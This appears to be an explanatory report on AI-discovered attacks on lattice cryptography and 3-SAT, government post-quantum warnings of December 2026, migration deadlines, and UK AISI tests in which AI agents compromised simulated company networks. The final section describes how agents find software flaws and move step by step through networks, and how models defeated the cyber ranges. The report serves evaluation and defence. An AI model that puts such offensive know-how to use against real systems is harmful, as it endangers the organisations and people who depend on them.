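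Most of the gap comes from factors that the simplified formula leaves out of the exponent. With n = 256, the full formula gives 2^(64 × poly(k)). If poly(k) were k⁴, chosen only for illustration, it would equal 16 for ML-KEM-512 and raise the cost from 2^64 to 2^1024. Constants in the exponent have the same effect. A constant of 10 would raise the cost to 2^640, even without poly(k). The simplified formula also leaves out factors that multiply the total cost, but these matter less.

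The best earlier attack needs far fewer operations. ML-KEM's designers estimated that it takes about 2^151 elementary operations against ML-KEM-512, which is still far too many to carry out. Those operations also run on ordinary computers, where each one requires far fewer resources than a quantum operation.

The new attack would be faster than the old one if designers made the polynomials much longer. With the illustrative factor of 16, and assuming the old attack's exponent grows in proportion to n, the new attack would take 2^2304 steps at n = 4,096, sixteen times the actual length, and the old one about 2^2400. The new attack would therefore overtake the old one only at lengths where neither could ever finish. Since the real number of steps at n = 256 is far above 2^1000, the new attack would probably overtake the old one at an even greater length.

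To raise the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, their designers kept n at 256 and increased the number of polynomials. The three sizes of ML-KEM use k = 2, 3 and 4 polynomials. The designers estimated that the best earlier attack would take about 2^151, 2^215 and 2^287 operations on these sizes. If poly(k) = k⁴, the new attack would take 2^1024, 2^5184 and 2^16384. Increasing k therefore slows the new attack even more than the earlier one, so the new attack never gains the advantage it would have if n grew.

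This protection depends on the attack's poor handling of k. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on encryption might strongly depend on whether someone can improve it. If a later version removed k from the exponent, all three sizes of ML-KEM would take about the same number of steps to break, because they share n = 256, so choosing a larger size would add little protection. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

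According to Thoughtworks, the attack needs billions of reliable qubits, while the largest machines have a few thousand error-prone ones. This gap is less reassuring than it seems, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA are meant for a world with large quantum computers. A machine big enough for the attack could easily break RSA. The lasting defence of the newer schemes therefore has to be the number of operations the attack requires.

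Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen. It called the result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in them later, as The Block reported. This seems fair, because the attack is useless today but removes one reason to believe that the extra structure is harmless.

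### Unstructured lattices and failed attacks

The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the four papers together show how a solution to one lattice problem helps with another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work.

Proofs that connect problems in this way are called reductions, and cryptographers value them highly. Regev's original paper on LWE contained a proof that anyone who could solve LWE for random tables could, with a quantum computer, also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. A scheme with such a proof cannot have an isolated weakness in its choice of random numbers, because any attack on it would also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. The proof does not show that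 this older problem is hard, and it often applies only to keys larger than people want to use.

Anthropic also reported that it tried and failed to extend the quantum attack into a practical threat to widely used schemes. It found no improved attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, and no improved quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG regards these failures and the new proofs as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

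On its own, a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists, because the model may have looked in the wrong places. Anthropic's failed searches are somewhat stronger evidence than usual because its models did find a new attack on structured lattices, which shows that they can find at least some attacks.

### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Unlike the attack on HAWK-256, the lattice attack can't be run at real key sizes, so people have to check it by reading the proof. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits told the Wall Street Journal that results like this are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

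Earlier proofs of this kind have failed. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector. Its estimate would have been off by a factor of at most about n^4.5, where n is the lattice's dimension, while earlier polynomial-time methods could be off by an exponential factor. *That IACR preprint* (Aaronson, 2024) called the result an extremely big deal if correct. Chen withdrew the claim the same month after readers found a bug.

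Many attempts of this kind go through the dihedral coset problem. The attacker receives many quantum states, each a blend of a random number x and the shifted number x + s, and has to find the shift s. Measuring a state yields either x or x + s, which alone reveals nothing about s because x is random. Regev showed in 2002 that a good enough solution would also solve lattice problems. But Greg Kuperberg's algorithm, the best known for finding the shift, gives no improvement over ordinary computers when applied to LWE, according to *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025). People had already reached quasi-polynomial running time on a variant of the problem, using the algorithm in that paper.

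In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems that also went through the dihedral coset problem. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm cannot work because it discards too much of the information it measures, so no repair to Simon's proof could make it work.

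Anthropic's paper starts out more credible than these two claims did, because several cryptographers had two weeks to examine it before publication. But they called their assessment initial, and someone could still find an error.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The October result concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" consists of clauses with at most three variables each. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Making a and c true satisfies both clauses in this example. A formula with n variables allows 2^n choices, and every known method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n on the hardest formulas. The best method known before October took about 1.307^n steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30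 for trying every choice.

3-SAT matters to cryptographers because many other problems can be rewritten as 3-SAT problems. For example, the problem of finding the AES key that turns a given message into a given ciphertext can be written as a long 3-SAT formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP and, if it were fast enough in practice, would break almost all encryption.

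The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999, rules out much smaller gains. It holds that 3-SAT requires exponential time, meaning at least c^n steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c greater than 1. Refuting it would require a subexponential algorithm, one whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as 2^√n. With 10,000 variables, 2^√n is 2^100, which is far less than 2^10000 but still enormous.

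OpenAI's model found an algorithm that counts all the solutions of a formula, which also reveals whether any exist. For a formula with n variables, it takes about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is one, reducing the exponent to n/2 would take a formula with 2^256, or about 10^77, variables. At that size, log n is 256, its square root is 16, and log log n is 8, so the exponent is n × 8/16.

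Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, is dated 26 October, one day after OpenAI's. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) lists its author as Claude.

### How far others have checked the refutation

OpenAI dates its model's proof to 16 October and checked it the next day with Lean, the proof-verifying program that also helped with the AES attack, according to Enter.co. Lean can confirm that each step follows from stated definitions and rules, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the theorem Lean checked has a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper, with the log log n factor squared. Either bound would refute the hypothesis.

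In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the theorem that OpenAI had given to Lean and found that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound. This rules out the most obvious way a machine-checked proof can be misleading. He did not assess the proof itself.

A group led by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine it. The three warned against treating their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data, Enter.co reported. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. In late October the group had not yet given a verdict. A day earlier, a panel of mathematics advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers access before others.

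Some other researchers already treat the hypothesis as refuted. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) does so, and the title of *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) strongly suggests the same position. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) instead refers to the results as claims, as does the title of *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026). Proofs from two companies and a Lean check make a mistake unlikely, but the experts' verdict would still matter a lot.

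### An algorithm for impossibly large formulas

Using the paper's own settings, Szeider also calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm in the main text tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix does the same on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to save time.

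*Lowered crossover points* examines a family of algorithms related to Anthropic's and concludes that tuning helps, but that even with the best settings none of them gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. That limit depends on a simplified model of the running time, and a fundamentally different algorithm might do better.

The theoretical damage is larger, because hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis in order to show that other problems have no fast algorithm. If the refutation holds, those arguments no longer rule out fast algorithms, but the problems do not all become easier. *Monotone Local Search* explains that subexponential algorithms would follow for problems such as vertex cover, where the task is to choose a few points of a network that touch every link, but would not obviously follow if the chosen points also had to be connected to each other. The natural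 formula for that condition needs about n log n variables. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than a factor of √(log n), so the extra variables more than cancel the speedup.

Encodings of this kind also limit attacks on encryption. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation. It calls them slightly subexponential and separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm. They matter for theory because they run on ordinary computers. But any attack that uses OpenAI's algorithm as published has the same threshold, so at real key sizes it would amount to trying every possibility.

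### RSA and elliptic curves

Thoughtworks stresses that the lattice papers do not address factoring or elliptic curves. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that researchers told CoinDesk the work does not threaten RSA, Bitcoin or Ethereum. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who received an advance copy, said the same of Bitcoin and Ethereum, which use elliptic-curve signatures.

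Some people in cryptocurrency nevertheless want to rely less on lattices. Ethereum researcher Justin Drake thought the result vindicated plans to replace today's signatures with ones built only from hash functions. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called for new building blocks for systems that compute on encrypted data, at least as a backup, The Block reported.

The loss of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes little for RSA, which never depended on it. Mathematicians have had subexponential factoring algorithms for decades. A 2048-bit RSA key has more than 2^1000 possible prime factors, but the fastest known method needs only about as much work as trying 2^107 keys. RSA users made up for this by choosing longer keys.

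A new asymptotic attack could do more damage to elliptic-curve cryptography. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key offers about 128 bits of security because nobody has found a subexponential attack on well-chosen curves that runs on ordinary computers. An efficient one could make today's short keys unsafe.

The 3-SAT algorithms do not provide that attack. Writing out the curve calculation for a 256-bit key as a formula in the straightforward way takes more than a hundred million variables, or about 2^27, which is far fewer than the 2^131071 at which OpenAI's algorithm begins to save work.

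The autumn's results still give some reason for doubt about RSA and elliptic curves. AI models made progress on problems that specialists had studied for decades, and no one has proved that factoring or the elliptic-curve problem is hard. Free Press Journal reported that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, concluded that people should use AI to design future standards if the lattice results hold. How much the results should lower confidence in RSA depends on how hard models have already tried to break it. CIRG has urged AI companies to publish which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they put into each. A detailed record of failed attempts at factoring would be better evidence about RSA than the lattice papers or the work on 3-SAT.

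## The government warnings of December 2026 and the change of encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised the people who run and supply America's military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the encryption already in use, but did not say which encryption. A US official and a British official both said that the NSA was not referring to the lattice attack Anthropic had published on 30 November.

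### The RSA rumour

Anthropic sent its lattice papers to outside cryptographers around 16 November, two weeks before publication. It also showed the results to the US government, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). On 23 November a separate paper described how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on 2048-bit RSA more efficient, though the attack would still need a machine that nobody has built.

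The public first heard of a possible incident on Sunday 29 November. An Anthropic researcher posted a link to the newly formed CIRG, with a warning that cryptanalysts were preparing to respond to a significant incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. People guessed that Anthropic could break either today's public-key encryption or its post-quantum replacements. One version of the rumour was that 2048-bit RSA had been broken, but nobody produced any evidence.

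The next day, hours before Anthropic published, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing on whether AI models could break encryption. MeriTalk reported that they wanted to hear from Anthropic, OpenAI and three federal agencies. The papers contained no attack on RSA, and CIRG published its reassuring assessment of them the same day.

The NSA's warning came two days later. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed it in a joint statement the same night. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to accelerate their transition "aggressively", starting with the riskiest systems, and called on cryptographers to revisit their projections now that AI provides better tools for analysis.

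### Two descriptions of the threat

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the press release, in which the NSA wrote that discoveries by "frontier SI companies", together with older concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for what others call frontier AI. On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

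Both descriptions can be true. The NSA discussed the new discoveries together with the danger from quantum computers and gave no date for either. An attack that nobody can carry out yet is still a significant threat to a network whose information must stay secret for decades. The NSA was also addressing the operators of classified systems, whose opponents have large budgets, while the joint statement addressed industry and the public.

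The joint statement does not rule out an attack that is possible now but too expensive for most attackers. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggests that the attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford it, and would become widespread only if someone improved it. British officials were more reassuring and said there was "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. Taken literally, this rules out even an expensive attack that is possible today, but the officials may have just shortened the American phrase.

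Neither American statement names the affected schemes or gives the resources an attack would require. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The Czech cyber agency NÚKIB went further and called the NSA's message a general warning without published technical reasons. According to iDNES.cz's *NÚKIB*, the agency told the Czech press that no public paper or mathematical proof showed greater urgency than before. NÚKIB described the public record accurately, but British officials confirmed that something new lay behind the warning.

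### What officials have said about the finding

*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, quotes a US official who said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice work. The official declined to say which companies had disclosed the weaknesses.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the fullest account on 3 December. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected other algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery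 from its US partner through classified channels, so his confirmation depends at least partly on American information.

Whitehouse spoke of one discovery, while the NSA wrote of several discoveries and several companies. Two companies may have found the same weakness, or the NSA may know of more than it shared. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised people to assume it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. That covers nearly all the public-key cryptography that predates the post-quantum standards, so his advice does little to narrow down what was found.

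### Whether the guidance points to elliptic curves

Along with its press release, the NSA published technical guidance asking operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to check particularly for ones the NSA has not approved. Its examples were DSA (an old signature scheme), outdated settings of Diffie-Hellman key agreement, EdDSA (a family of elliptic-curve signatures), pairing-based cryptography, and all elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 (the numbers are key lengths in bits). The list does not include RSA, but its last item covers P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that protect most web connections that don't use post-quantum encryption.

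From this Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Pairing-based schemes mostly use curves of about the same strength, which he took as another hint. He also expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned none.

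A partial weakness could explain why the NSA still accepts P-384. Breaking a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps with the best public method, and breaking P-384 takes about 2^192. If a new method reduced both exponents by a third, breaking the 256-bit curve would take about 2^85 steps. Machines performing 10^18 steps a second would need between one and two years for that, so only a few governments could carry out such an attack. Breaking P-384 would still take about 2^128 steps, as many as the 256-bit curve requires now.

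Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, was less confident in drawing conclusions from the same list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the agency would probably have published the same list even without a new attack. The wording supports him, because the NSA presents the items as examples of algorithms missing from its approved suites.

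Hurst's explanation is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows it is slow to change its systems. In 2008 the White House told agencies to start signing their internet address records by December 2009, so that nobody could forge them. Nearly seventeen years after that deadline, NIST can still find federal domains without signatures.

Hurst is right that the list is weak evidence about elliptic curves. But he wrote before Whitehouse spoke, and slow agencies and general progress in AI do not explain a specific finding that Whitehouse called new and valid. The investor Nic Carter offered two other explanations in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or solve the elliptic-curve problem, or the NSA was worried about lattices.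 The second explanation is now hard to believe, because the NSA told everyone to move to lattice-based schemes and the US official said the finding was a different one.

That leaves RSA and elliptic curves as the main candidates. The NSA accepts 3072-bit RSA as a temporary measure and even 2048-bit RSA for some old systems, which would be odd if it knew how to factor such large numbers with little computing power. But it might accept that risk if it had no other option for old equipment. Elliptic curves are the better guess, but the public evidence does not show whether the finding affects them or, if it does, how badly it weakens them.

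### Replacing the old schemes

The NSA's guidance sets out six steps, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The first is to list everywhere an organisation uses cryptography, including web servers, remote logins, wi-fi, identity cards and the signatures on software. Operators then have to install post-quantum updates, reissue certificates and sign their software again with new algorithms. They should isolate and monitor any system they cannot upgrade.

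Web connections are often the quickest thing to improve. They use a protocol called TLS, and only its latest version, TLS 1.3, has post-quantum options. Switching these on often requires only a change of settings.

Most of these connections use a hybrid scheme, which runs two key agreements at once. The common one, X25519MLKEM768, combines a key agreement on Curve25519 with one using ML-KEM-768. The browser and the server derive their encryption key from both results, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. If the undisclosed finding breaks Curve25519, the connection is still as safe as ML-KEM. The NSA used to recommend against hybrids but now accepts this one, which Valsorda sees as a sign of how rushed the agency is.

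Signatures take longer to replace. A computer decides which websites and updates to trust by following a chain of signatures back to one of a few root keys it already holds. Hurst explains that if an attacker can forge signatures under an old root, every computer that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it also trusts a new post-quantum root. An organisation therefore gets the full benefit of post-quantum signatures only when it has removed the last weak key.

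Where ML-DSA signatures are not yet available, the NSA suggests 3072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys. These offer more protection than 2048-bit RSA and P-256 against attacks run on ordinary computers. They offer little against quantum computers, because doubling the key length only increases the number of operations Shor's method needs by about eight times. The NSA (2024) answered "No" to the question of whether larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys would address the quantum threat.

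The NSA requires national security systems to use the largest versions of the new standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, at every classification level. It also approves LMS and XMSS, two signature schemes built from hash functions, for software and firmware (the software built into a device). Neither scheme relies on lattices, so a better lattice attack would not let anyone forge a firmware update signed with them. Stern (2026) presented the approved list at a conference in March and did not expect major revisions to it. The December guidance restates the list.

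### The deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", in June 2026. A White House memo to agencies the same month, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), requires them to migrate in order of priority. News reports disagree about the deadline for completing the transition. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin give 2035 as the final deadline and 2030 as the first of two earlier deadlines for the most important systems. MeriTalk's more detailed account of the memo agrees with Matishak and Martin, so their version is probably correct.

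Britain has a similar timetable. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* gives the deadlines as 2028 for a complete inventory and an initial plan, 2031 for the most urgent migrations and 2035 for everything else. Under the European Union's 2025 roadmap, member states should begin migrating by the end of 2026 and protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2030.

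| Who | First steps | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Prioritised migration from June 2026 | Key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | 2035, depending on risk and available products |
| US national security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 | Covered by separate NSA rules | Covered by separate NSA rules |
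| United Kingdom | Inventory and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | Begin by the end of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |

The NCSC responded to the December warning by pointing organisations back to the existing British timetable, which did not change. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the warning reinforced the need for those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

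The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said waiting until 2031 was "too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, replied for the government that nobody was underestimating the threat and that a rapid review of departments' cyber defences was under way.

The eight technology companies called for migration as soon as possible, and Google has set itself a target of 2029. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who says that ordinary people need to do little themselves because the work falls on the organisations that design and run the systems. Some of the loudest calls for speed come from companies that sell migration services and so stand to profit, but NIST and CIRG also want organisations to continue migrating.

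### Mosca's inequality

Whether 2031 is too late depends on three lengths of time, which the mathematician Michele Mosca combined in a rule. Let x be the years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration takes, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 15 years, its migration takes 5 years, and an attack arrives in year 12. A record sent today must stay secret until year 15, but an eavesdropper who copied it can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 3 years. A record sent in year 5, just before the hospital finishes, must stay secret until year 20, so it is exposed for 8 years. This is the worst case, and it matches the rule: 15 + 5 − 12 = 8.

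The rule also applies to the American deadlines. If an important system changes its key agreement at the end of 2030, four years after the warning, and an attack arrives at the end of 2035, about nine years after the warning, the last 15-year secrets sent under the old encryption will be exposed for 15 + 4 − 9 = 10 years. If a less important system changes only at the end of 2035, an attacker will be able to read the last of its 15-year secrets sent under the old encryption for the whole 15 years.

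Nobody knows z, and the events of 2026 have made it more uncertain. Google's March estimate for elliptic curves shortens z if quantum hardware keeps improving. A method that runs on ordinary computers could shorten it much more, because attackers would not have to wait for a new kind of machine. For anyone who already has such a method and enough computers, z is zero. They could read data sent with the old encryption as soon as it was sent, and each year of migration would add another year's worth of readable data.

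CBS News observed that hackers might steal code-breaking algorithms from the AI companies that find them. Such a theft could have the same effect as if the hackers had found the algorithms themselves. Philip Reiner, of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that these companies need to protect their models like national security assets.

For signatures, the risk depends on how long a device will trust the old key. A water utility might buy a controller with a fixed elliptic-curve key for checking updates and plan to use it for 20 years. If a working attack is developed after 12 years, an attacker could forge updates for the last 8. The utility could not fix this by changing its settings, because the key is built into the hardware. The NSA warned that buying such equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacements, and Hurst suggests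 asking the vendor before signing the contract how to change the algorithm. If the change would require replacing the whole circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

### Preparing to change again

CIRG recommended continuing the transition despite Anthropic's attack on structured lattices. A delay would leave organisations on systems like RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. But the transition also concentrates risk, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices. A single strong enough advance against these lattices could weaken both key agreement and signatures.

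CIRG therefore urged NIST to prioritise standardising schemes with different designs, and advised organisations to use the highest security level that each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids whose parts depend on different mathematics. The common web hybrid meets this criterion now, but once a large quantum computer exists, its elliptic-curve half will offer no protection and its security will depend entirely on ML-KEM. Combining ML-KEM with a scheme based on error-correcting codes would leave a quantum attacker with two independent problems to solve. However, messages would be larger, and the additional code would give programmers more chances to make mistakes.

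Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and CIRG member, warned that reacting to each new result with premature changes could do more harm than good. He and the rest of the group prefer crypto-agility, the ability to replace one scheme with another without rebuilding the system. On 3 December, the NCSC argued in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to. The security company QuSecure told MeriTalk that changes take years partly because many applications and devices come with their own encryption code, so an organisation has to update each of them separately.

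An agile system, which can use several encryption schemes, may still accept an old one, and an attacker who can interfere with a connection may be able to trick both sides into using it. The NSA therefore told operators to turn off the old settings once the new ones work.

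## How well AI models hack in tests

On 1 December 2026, the day before the NSA's warning about encryption, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. In April, the best model had completed an attack only on a small, almost undefended network, and in only three of ten attempts. It is less clear how the newer models would do against a network with people watching for intruders, because neither simulation had any.

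### How an agent finds flaws and crosses a network

An agent combines a model with a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. To look for a flaw in code, the model finds the places where data comes in from outside and checks what the programmer assumed about that data. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name but never checks the length. The model can run the program with a longer name and see whether the program rejects it, crashes or does something odd. A crash reveals a mistake, but turning that mistake into an exploit can take much longer than finding it, because the attacker has to control what the program does next.

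Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so agents also check each other's findings. The UK Government says that in a trial on its own code, one team put each collection of published code through six stages, in which agents sorted the suspected flaws, challenged them and judged what was left.

An agent attacking a network keeps track of the machines and accounts it can reach and uses what it gains at each step to attempt the next. Long attacks are hard because every step is another chance to fail. An attacker that cannot recover from a failed step would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time if each step works 95% of the time, and 72% of the time if each step works 99% of the time. An agent that notices a failed step and tries another way succeeds more often.

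### The Last Ones

AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. In 2023 the best models could do tasks suited to people with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete some that typically require ten years of experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks in April 2026.

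Each of these tasks tests only a few skills, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

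AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that resembles an ordinary office network.

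Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and one that succeeds in 6 of 10 between about 26% and 88%. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, although the first success on Cooling Tower suggests otherwise. If the improvement was real, it did not require a huge gain in reliability. In the simple calculation above, the success rate of a 32-step attack doubles from 30% to 60% when the failure rate at each step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%.

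The Last Ones was an easy target because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and actions that would normally set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A higher limit would probably have raised its score.

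### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed groups of Windows machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that automatically looks for malicious activity on each machine. Zero Energy has no planted attack route, unlike The Last Ones, whose designers planted flaws for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

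The models started without login details and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research division's machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time.

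GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Drawing partly on cryptography, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this kind of original research in its earlier ranges.

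| Range | Model | Attempts completed | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated only |
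| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated only |

A wrongly configured router in the range made the task easier than AISI had intended. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the machines that faced the outside world. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. They are more informative about what an intruder could do after getting in another way, such as by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test both starting positions in a later version.

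AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. That may have helped the models, since they were looking for such a secret. The machines lacked recent patches, and unlike most company networks, the simulated network had no cloud services or real users.

The biggest omission was a security team to investigate alarms, disconnect machines or change passwords during the 15 hours of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. But GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws, so its success on Zero Energy may not carry over to networks where it also has to stay hidden.

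AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve their performance. But they might do worse against a company with an alert security team. NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

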